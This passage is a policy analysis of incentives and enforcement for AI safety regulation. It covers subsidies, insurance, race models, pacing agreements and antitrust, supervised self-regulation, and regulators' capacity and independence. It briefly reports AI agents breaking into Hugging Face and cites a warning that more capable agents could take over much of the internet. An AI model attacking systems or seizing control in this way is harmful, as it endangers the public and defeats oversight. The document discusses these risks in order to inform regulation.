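In the earlier example, a developer gained $50 million by skipping a safety test and faced a 10% chance of a $300 million fine, an expected loss of only $30 million. A reward for compliance would make following the rule more profitable if it exceeded $20 million and violators could never collect it. If violators collected it 60% of the time, it would have to exceed $50 million, and if they always collected it, no amount would be enough. Somebody therefore has to check which developers complied, which requires much the same tests and inspectors as catching violators.

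| Instrument | Who pays | What someone must measure | How an unsafe developer could benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety research | The companies, sometimes taxpayers | Whether each company contributes | Use the others' results and contribute little |
| Tax credit | Taxpayers | How much spending really goes to safety | Relabel ordinary research |
| Purchasing preference | Government buyers, through higher prices or less choice | Whether the system in use is safe | Prepare a special version for certification |
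| Legal protection | Accident victims, who may lose compensation | Whether the company met the standard | Meet an easy standard on paper |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers and their customers | How likely and how costly an accident is | Hide problems, or find a lenient insurer |

### Shared research and tax credits

Developers that need the same test can build it together. If this cut the cost of the test in the example from $60 million to $35 million, g would fall from $50 million to $25 million, and the existing fine would be enough. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint testing, exchanges of information and pooled resources as ways to collaborate.

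A company that publishes a new safety technique has paid to develop something its rivals can copy. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) suggests letting the inventor patent the technique but requiring them to license it to anyone who pays a modest fee. The fee would reward the inventor but raise the cost of safety for everyone else. A public grant would reward the inventor without adding that cost.

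Arbel, a law professor, has also joined the tax scholar Mirit Eyal in proposing a tax credit for safety research. They modelled it on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised medicines for rare diseases and led to hundreds of approved drugs. Frontier developers can already raise plenty of money, so the credit is meant to influence how they spend it. Arbel gives the example of OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but, by his account, gave the team 1–2%.

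A tax credit does little to offset the cost of delaying a release. Much of the $60 million in the example is lost sales, and if only $10 million is research spending, a 50% credit saves the developer $5 million. Tax credits are therefore better suited to research that does not delay a release.

They also require the tax office to tell safety research from other research. Training models on human feedback, for instance, began partly as safety work and then made chatbots far more useful to customers. Arbel accepts that this is the most serious objection, but thinks developers would have little reason to divert a modest subsidy into improving capabilities, which they already fund heavily. Even without diverting any money, though, a company can claim the credit for work it was going to do anyway.

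An auditor could limit the credit to a published list of activities, such as tests that outsiders design. That would make the credit harder to exploit, but it would fund fewer new ideas.

### Rewards for buying safe systems

Arbel also proposes a tax credit for customers who buy certified AI, perhaps 10% of the price. Foreign developers would have a reason to seek certification too, much as foreign manufacturers redesigned their appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency subsidies. At Anthropic's run rate of May 2026, a 10% credit for all its customers would be worth $4.7 billion a year, about eleven times the reduced estimate of what a month's delay costs the company.

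With that much money at stake, developers would have a strong incentive to cheat on the certificate. Buyers of Volkswagen's early diesel Jettas received a $1,300 federal tax credit for choosing an efficient, clean car. The Los Angeles Times estimated in 2015 that taxpayers had spent up to $51 million on these credits for cars with the cheating software.

Preferring certified systems in government purchasing costs the state less, because agencies buy AI anyway. In July 2025 the US defence department awarded four developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. A developer that kept 40% of that as profit would earn $80 million, which outweighs the $50 million gain in the example but not a gain of $430 million. The agency also has to want safety, because a government can use its budget to weaken restrictions as well as to reward them. Arbel cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of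 War as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to leading developers, but that dispute concerned limits Anthropic wanted to keep on military uses of its models.

Public recognition is cheaper still. Arbel points out that workplaces in a voluntary American safety programme, which lets them fly a special flag, have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average. However, the programme admits only workplaces that already have good safety records, so the figure does not show how much the flag reduces injuries.

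### Legal protection for meeting a standard

A safe harbour shields a company from some legal consequences if it meets a certain standard. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it found a violation through its own review and otherwise substantially followed a recognised risk framework. This rewards companies for looking for problems, whereas large fines can discourage them from doing so.

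The danger is that a company does only what the standard requires, even when it knows of a risk the standard misses. Standards based on documents are also easy to satisfy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined developer to game, and notes that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy.

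Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed AI legislation. A legislature could compromise by protecting compliant companies from punitive damages while preserving victims' right to compensation.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can turn a rare, enormous loss into a yearly premium for the developer. Suppose the law required $6 billion of cover for the accident in the example, and skipping the test made that accident one percentage point more likely. An insurer that knew about the skipped test would charge at least $60 million more. Skipping it would then leave the developer at least $10 million worse off, even after the $50 million gain, so the developer would run the test.

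If the insurer cannot tell who ran the test, it has to charge everyone the same, and skipping the test becomes profitable again. Insurance could even make matters worse, because the developer no longer pays for an accident out of its own pocket. Insurers may also compete for clients by asking fewer questions, unless a regulator sets minimum inspections.

"Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort" (2011), by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, describes a case where pricing worked. Michigan's state fund stopped paying for leaks from underground fuel tanks, so tank owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for risky tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20%. But those insurers could learn from thousands of tanks and leaks, while there are only a few frontier AI developers and no AI catastrophe from which to calculate a premium.

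Nuclear power is closer to AI in this respect. American reactor operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance per site, and if an accident costs more, they all pay into a pool that brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in the others' safety. In return, the law caps their liability, so damage above the cap falls to Congress or the victims. An AI pool would also leave some of the damage from the largest disasters uncovered.

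### Rewards and punishments in a race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in a model of an AI race. It builds on the same group's *To regulate or not* (2019).

Two teams advance over many rounds towards a large prize. A safe team pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1, but if it wins, it loses everything with probability r. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

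When the prize is large enough to outweigh the smaller earnings along the way, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if

r > 1 − 1/s

But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe conduct spreads only if

r > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the two conditions give these results:

| Chance of disaster | Better for both teams | What teams end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
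| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

Incentives are needed in the middle row, and in the model the teams provide them. A safe team can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, or speed up a safe rival by sharing staff and knowledge. Either action also slows the team that takes it.

Punishment can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender. If it is strong enough to stop both, it favours safe conduct throughout the middle range. A reward helps only if it speeds up the recipient more than it slows the giver. If the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, rewarding teams can compete with unsafe ones once the chance of disaster exceeds 44%, instead of 78%. But safe teams that accept help and give none outcompete rewarding teams, which therefore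 remain rare. Han and colleagues found punishment at least as effective as reward in most of the middle range.

When the chance of disaster is below 33%, punishment that sets the punisher back only a little but its target a lot does harm. At a 20% chance, two unsafe teams expect to earn 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as much as two safe ones. Punishment can still drive unsafe teams out, which slows development to avoid a risk that was worth taking. Rewards did not have this effect, so Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the size of the risk is unknown and punishment when the risk is clearly high.

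That advice is hard to apply to catastrophic risk, because a disaster in the model destroys only the developer's own gains. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by more than safe development would have earned, unsafe development would no longer be worthwhile even at 20%.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) extends the model by letting teams pledge to be safe and sanctioning only those that break their pledge. Low-risk work can then stay unrestricted, while teams can still commit to safety where the danger is greater. The pledge has to be binding, however, so AI companies would need somebody to enforce it.

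### Proposals to slow down together

In Gan's model, a month's delay costs a laboratory far less if its rivals slow down too. An agreement to slow down together could therefore reduce the cost of safety by more than any subsidy discussed here.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. Amodei and several other senior figures signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

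Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He believes that an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
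- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The later steps need evaluators because a company is unlikely to slow down based only on a rival's word. The blogger thezvi writes that evaluators have so far had less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

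Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not address Amodei's main worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a more precise scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

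### The antitrust problem

America's Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements, including those that do nothing but restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. An agreement to stop developing products could be one of them.

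Felstead shows how antitrust law penalises well-designed agreements to pause. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but each fears that the others will continue. Firm commitments, verification and consequences for leaving would make a pause hold, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding endangered the public.

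Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down, which made paid subscriptions less valuable. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs still have to show that the executives agreed to slow down rather than merely praised the same essay. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their loss, so even a weak case may make companies cautious.

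Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. His predecessor Lina Khan and the current and former heads of the Justice Department's antitrust division also doubted that companies needed a waiver.

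They are probably right about exchanging information, because a 2014 government statement already explains that competitors can generally share technical details of cyber threats. Mondaq notes that the statement does not settle whether competitors can agree on release dates or the pace of development, which a joint slowdown requires.

Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The department reopened this service in July and the following month withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter from the department also would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

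### What the sceptics replied

The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under an antitrust waiver. David Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using the waiver request as a pretext for a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing the race.

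These objections have some force, because a company in the lead benefits from an agreement that keeps everyone in place. Companies have also used safety cooperation to hide collusion. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, during joint work on cleaning diesel exhaust, not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. An AI agreement could similarly keep companies from exceeding the minimum safety standard.

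Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued instead that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. This incentive works for faults that customers notice, but much less well for harm to people who aren't customers.

A limit set by a legislature would reduce both the legal problem and the suspicion of a cartel. Felstead notes that companies obeying a statute are not conspiring, and a public limit could bind newcomers as well as leaders. Amodei has moved in this direction with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which proposes legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a wider system for pacing development. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

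### Supervised self-regulation

An industry body supervised by the government could be a middle way between government regulation and self-regulation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, and their fees pay for most of its work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

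In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes a similar body for AI. It could require outside experts to try to make each model misbehave before release. Every member company would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors whom a government agency would have to approve. Industry money would let the body pay market salaries, and safety staff on loan from the companies could help write its rules.

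FINRA can impose substantial penalties. Its largest, in 2021, included a $57 million fine for the trading app Robinhood, about 6% of the firm's revenue the year before. Expulsion is a stronger threat, since a firm generally cannot deal with the public unless it is a FINRA member. But in 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm under an expedited procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI self-regulator might also have to wait for government review before expelling a company.

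FINRA's record of detecting misconduct is mixed. A committee of its board found in 2009 that at least five sources had warned it about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud, years before the authorities stopped the fraud. The SEC did no better with Bernard Madoff's larger fraud. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in "The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct" (2019) that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

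The financial industry also shows that competitors who make their own rules can use them to fix prices. Members of the New York Stock Exchange charged customers fixed minimum commissions from 1792. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the practice because the SEC had the power to supervise it. The SEC ended fixed commissions the same year. Supervision could therefore protect an AI pacing agreement from antitrust suits, but consumers would then depend on the supervisor to stop any abuse.

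Conflicts of interest would be worse in AI because there are few frontier developers. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can discipline one without losing much of its income. If an AI body had six members paying equal fees, it would depend on each for a sixth of those fees, and each member would vote on rules for its direct rivals. Mark acknowledges the risk of capture but argues that companies already influence policy through private lobbying. A fixed levy and a majority of independent directors would reduce the conflicts of interest.

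### A publicly funded project

A government could also build AI itself, with safety as the main purpose. Taxpayers would pay for safety, and managers would not need to reach the market first. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an extreme version, a multinational consortium that would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. That would end the commercial race if governments could enforce the ban on everyone else, but they would again face the problem of enforcing a rule that is profitable to break.

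A project without a monopoly would struggle to keep up. In 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Apertus needed roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The project aimed more at openness and legal compliance than at safety, but it gives an idea of the scale a small country's public institutions have managed.

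A better-funded public project might become another competitor. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the risk rises when more firms share the same resources, and ministers who had spent billions on a project would want it to take the lead. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory meant to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and it still ended up competing. Its 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it, but nobody has tested that promise.

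A public laboratory could avoid joining the AI race by working on tests, safer training methods and defences, and giving the results away. This would lower the cost of safety for every developer without requiring them to share secrets with rivals. The laboratory's staff could measure success by how many companies adopted the methods. The staff would still need access to the most capable private models to know whether the methods worked, and a company with something to hide would grant that access only if the law required it.

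## Keeping the regulator able and willing to act

A regulator needs enough staff to investigate and enough independence to act on what it finds. The 10% chance of a penalty in earlier examples was based on the regulator bringing every case it could win. If it brings only half, the chance falls to 5%, and the penalty has to double to deter the same violation.

### Too few inspectors

The European Commission's AI Office had about 145 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, according to a Commission official cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Only about 35 supervised the most powerful models, work that will probably need more than 150 people. Hiring is slow because EU pay scales cannot match AI companies' salaries. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives almost the same staff count for the unit that evaluates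 models. The Commission is adding 38 people, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Even if they all worked on the most powerful models, the team would have only about half the staff it is likely to need.

Suppose the office has 30 people free to investigate, examining one release properly takes five of them a year, and companies release 30 covered models a year. The office can then examine six releases a year, so each release has a 20% chance of being examined. Hiring another 30 investigators would double that chance for perhaps €6 million a year, which would deter companies as much as doubling the fine.

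The United States has even less capacity. A draft House bill would authorise $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. But Congress would still have to provide the money, and the centre's guidelines would be voluntary.

### Boeing and delegated checks

A regulator without enough staff can let companies do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of aircraft makers to certify parts of their employers' designs on its behalf. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the FAA would need 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all of this work itself.

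Boeing wanted the 737 MAX to handle so much like older 737s that pilots would not need simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed the training, or $150 million on Southwest's first order. The MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing later made it more powerful without telling key FAA officials, and the FAA agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

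Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The House transportation committee later found that some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had known about safety concerns and not passed them on. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

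Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation but including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. A penalty of that size outweighs the $150 million Southwest discount only if the chance of paying it is above 62%. Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to avoid crashes, but that did not prevent them.

AI regulators delegate even more than the FAA does, since developers write their own safety frameworks and run most of their own tests. After the crashes, Congress let the FAA keep delegating, but required it to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work and made it illegal for managers to interfere with that work. An AI law could give the same protection to the people who sign off on a developer's safety tests.

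### Spending on lobbying and elections

Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Each was a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The filings add up to $5.79 million, although the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. The companies use different accounting methods, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

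These are small sums for such companies. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). At its May run rate, Anthropic took in enough revenue to cover its quarterly lobbying budget about every 24 minutes. If a rule would cost the company $430 million, a quarter's lobbying breaks even if it makes that rule half a percentage point less likely.

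The companies do not always lobby against regulation. OpenAI's filing covers safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information, and Anthropic's includes chip export controls. But they probably expect to influence the details, or they would not spend the money.

They and their investors spent far more on the November elections. Federal filings up to 20 October show that Leading the Future, a network that favours light federal rules, spent about $34 million, and groups that want stronger safeguards spent about $39 million, according to a CNBC count in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives later totals of at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for its main opponent, Public First.

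The AI industry and its investors funded both campaigns. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, while Anthropic provided half of the $80 million Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress after a Leading the Future affiliate spent about $8 million against him. But an Anthropic-backed group had spent about $15 million supporting him. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, was elected with Public First's help. Leading the Future backed 41 winners out of 48 candidates and Public First 10 out of 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. The money may matter more as a warning than for its effect on election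 results, because a legislator who writes a strict AI law can now expect a multimillion-dollar campaign to unseat them.

### California's stake in the boom

In January 2026, California's governor forecast deficits of $2.9 billion for the next budget year and $22 billion for the year after. By May he no longer expected either, mainly because rising AI shares had brought in more tax, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI boom helps erase California’s multibillion-dollar budget deficit*. According to CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026), the June budget relied on this revenue to postpone cuts to healthcare.

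The improvement may not last. In November, the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office projected a $2 billion deficit for the next budget year and deficits of more than $15 billion a year after that, or over $30 billion a year if the stock market crashes in 2027. It concluded that the boom had "masked" the gap between spending and revenue. In the Los Angeles Times' *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026), a finance department spokesperson replied that revenue was still surging and that voters had just approved larger reserves.

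California therefore loses money if investors lose confidence in AI. The analysts expected revenue to come in $11 billion above June's estimates. If the lawsuit against OpenAI alarmed investors enough to reduce that $11 billion by 1%, the state would lose $110 million, 275 times the $400,000 it could collect by counting one violation per incident.

The state sued anyway. It helps that Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, and that the attorney general does not write the budget. OpenAI may also matter less to the state's finances than larger technology companies. Taxes withheld on stock pay at a group of big listed technology companies, including Apple, Nvidia and Google but not OpenAI, made up about 10% of all income tax withholding in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s growing dependence on AI tax revenue creates budget volatility* (2026).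 The state might find it harder to refuse a weak settlement if the stock market were falling.

Federal agencies face conflicts of their own. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of chip smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The department then handed the case to the Justice Department. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays this account from The New York Times. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the sequence does not prove that Nvidia's lawyers changed the outcome. But Commerce did not restrict exports to Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, weeks after the newspaper's reports caused a scandal.

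### Washington against the states

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge those laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

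David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that 50 different sets of rules would stifle innovation and endanger America's lead, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group assumes would come from faster AI adoption, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate where the group's president, Matt Schruers, made a better argument, that state rules can conflict and that small companies can least afford to follow them all.

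Critics are right that a president cannot repeal a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, but pressure can work without either. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, a Republican's frontier AI bill died after the White House told the state Senate's leader that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

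Congress has not overridden state AI laws so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on them from a budget bill. The House's Frontier Act originally barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, who co-authored the bill, is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, which improves the prospects of her version.

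The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, does not fill the gap. Executives of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google promised "robust internal controls", board oversight and outside audits. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a voluntary statement of principles. Trump called it "morally binding", but no agency can fine a company for breaking it, so F is zero. A company that lied about following it might face a claim for deceiving consumers, though a prosecutor would struggle to prove that its controls were not "robust".

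The administration prefers voluntary arrangements because it fears losing America's technological advantage. In May, Trump postponed signing an order on government testing of new models for that reason. The version he signed in June made participation voluntary, according to Newsday (2026).

### Pressure on Brussels

In July 2026, the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington may treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

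Most frontier developers are American, so the largest fines would probably fall on American companies, even though the act also applies to European and Chinese ones. The threat of tariffs could also outweigh the benefit of a case. If a €150 million fine carried a 10% risk of tariffs that cost Europe €5 billion, the expected cost of those tariffs would be €500 million.

Before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its penalties where appropriate, because the whole system's credibility depended on them. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly plans formal proceedings. American pressure has therefore not stopped the early stages of enforcement, though the Commission has not yet had to decide on a fine.

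### Do strict rules protect the largest companies?

Many people worry instead that regulators will enforce safety rules too strictly and leave the market to companies that can afford lawyers. A $1 million compliance cost is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million and 20% for one that brings in $5 million.

Europe's privacy law gives this worry some support. In "Privacy and Market Concentration" (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the law's effect on the companies that supply websites with advertising and analytics tools. Shortly after the law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share. The number of suppliers that websites used had recovered by the end of the year.

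If strict AI safety laws mainly protected the largest developers, those developers should support them. Their record is mixed:

| Measure | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| California's SB 53 | Anthropic | OpenAI, until the Hugging Face break-in |
| Election of the RAISE Act's author | Anthropic-backed group | Network funded by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz |
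| Federal override of state AI laws | White House, technology trade group | Trade unions, privacy groups, 203 state legislators |

Most of the large companies fought the strictest proposal, SB 1047, which suggests that they expected it to cost them more than it would cost their rivals. Anthropic is the exception, and its support may mean that it sincerely wants the rules or that it expects to comply more cheaply than its competitors.

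The companies are more receptive to duties that cost them little. Congressman Sam Liccardo said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). These rules are the most likely to become a fixed cost that burdens only newcomers. The revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act spare small companies the heavier duties, so this concern applies more to a law without such a threshold.

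### Safety powers as a political weapon

A government that can block a model for safety reasons can also block it to punish a company it dislikes. In June, an export order took two Anthropic models off the market soon after the company's dispute with the administration over military uses. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the order unprecedented. Officials cited the models' hacking abilities, which were a real concern, but outsiders could not check whether the dispute had influenced the order.

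The administration then finished a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but kept it secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. The group's president, Brad Carson, also co-founded Public First, so he isn't neutral in the wider dispute, but publishing the framework would protect companies as much as the public. If nobody outside the government knows the criteria, officials can delay one developer and approve another without explaining why.

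Democrats could misuse such powers too. Senator Ed Markey joked after the election that his party would need to plant new forests for all the subpoenas it would print. Investigations may well be justified, but a company should be able to tell from published rules whether it has broken one, and appeal to a court if an official disagrees.

### Making enforcement harder to stop

Legislators can make a regulator's budget less dependent on politicians by charging the companies it supervises. At €200,000 each, 150 specialists would cost €30 million a year, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026. But the companies must not be able to choose their regulator or withhold the money. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from banks that could switch to another regulator. Washington Mutual alone provided 12–15% of the office's income. The office did little to stop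 Washington Mutual's reckless lending before the bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

Automatic penalties remove the decision about whether to punish. Under the American acid rain programme, which began in 1995, a power plant that emitted more sulphur dioxide than its permits allowed owed $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation. Permits usually cost a few hundred dollars or less per ton in the early years, and nearly every plant complied. An AI law could set automatic penalties for a missing framework or a late incident report, but not for inadequate safeguards, because no instrument can measure whether safeguards are adequate.

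A private right to sue lets victims act when the state does not. Illinois and Texas passed similar laws on facial recognition data in 2008 and 2009, but only Illinois let individuals sue. Illinois residents sued Facebook in 2015 and eventually received a $650 million settlement, whereas the Texas attorney general first sued under its law in 2022. Private lawsuits can also expose companies to excessive damages. In 2023 the restaurant chain White Castle faced possible damages that it estimated at $17 billion for scanning employees' fingerprints, and Illinois then limited such claims. For AI, legislators could give the right to sue only to people who have suffered harm and to employees punished for reporting a danger, as the failed Utah bill would have done for whistleblowers.

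When several enforcers can bring a case, a company or government has to influence all of them to prevent one. If each of three independent enforcers has a 30% chance of bringing a case, there is a 66% chance that at least one will. Reuters reports that several states are already suing OpenAI and that multiple attorneys general are investigating the break-ins. Enforcers can duplicate each other's work and demand contradictory changes. That is a fair argument for common federal standards, but Congress could set those standards and still let states enforce them. The EU is more exposed to pressure because only the Commission can enforce its rules for general-purpose models, although national authorities supervise most other AI systems.

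A regulator should publish its decisions, including decisions to close a case without a penalty. It can remove trade secrets and security details, but it should say which rule it considered, what it found and why it closed the case. Companies could then see what the law requires, and voters and courts could see whether the regulator treats similar companies alike.
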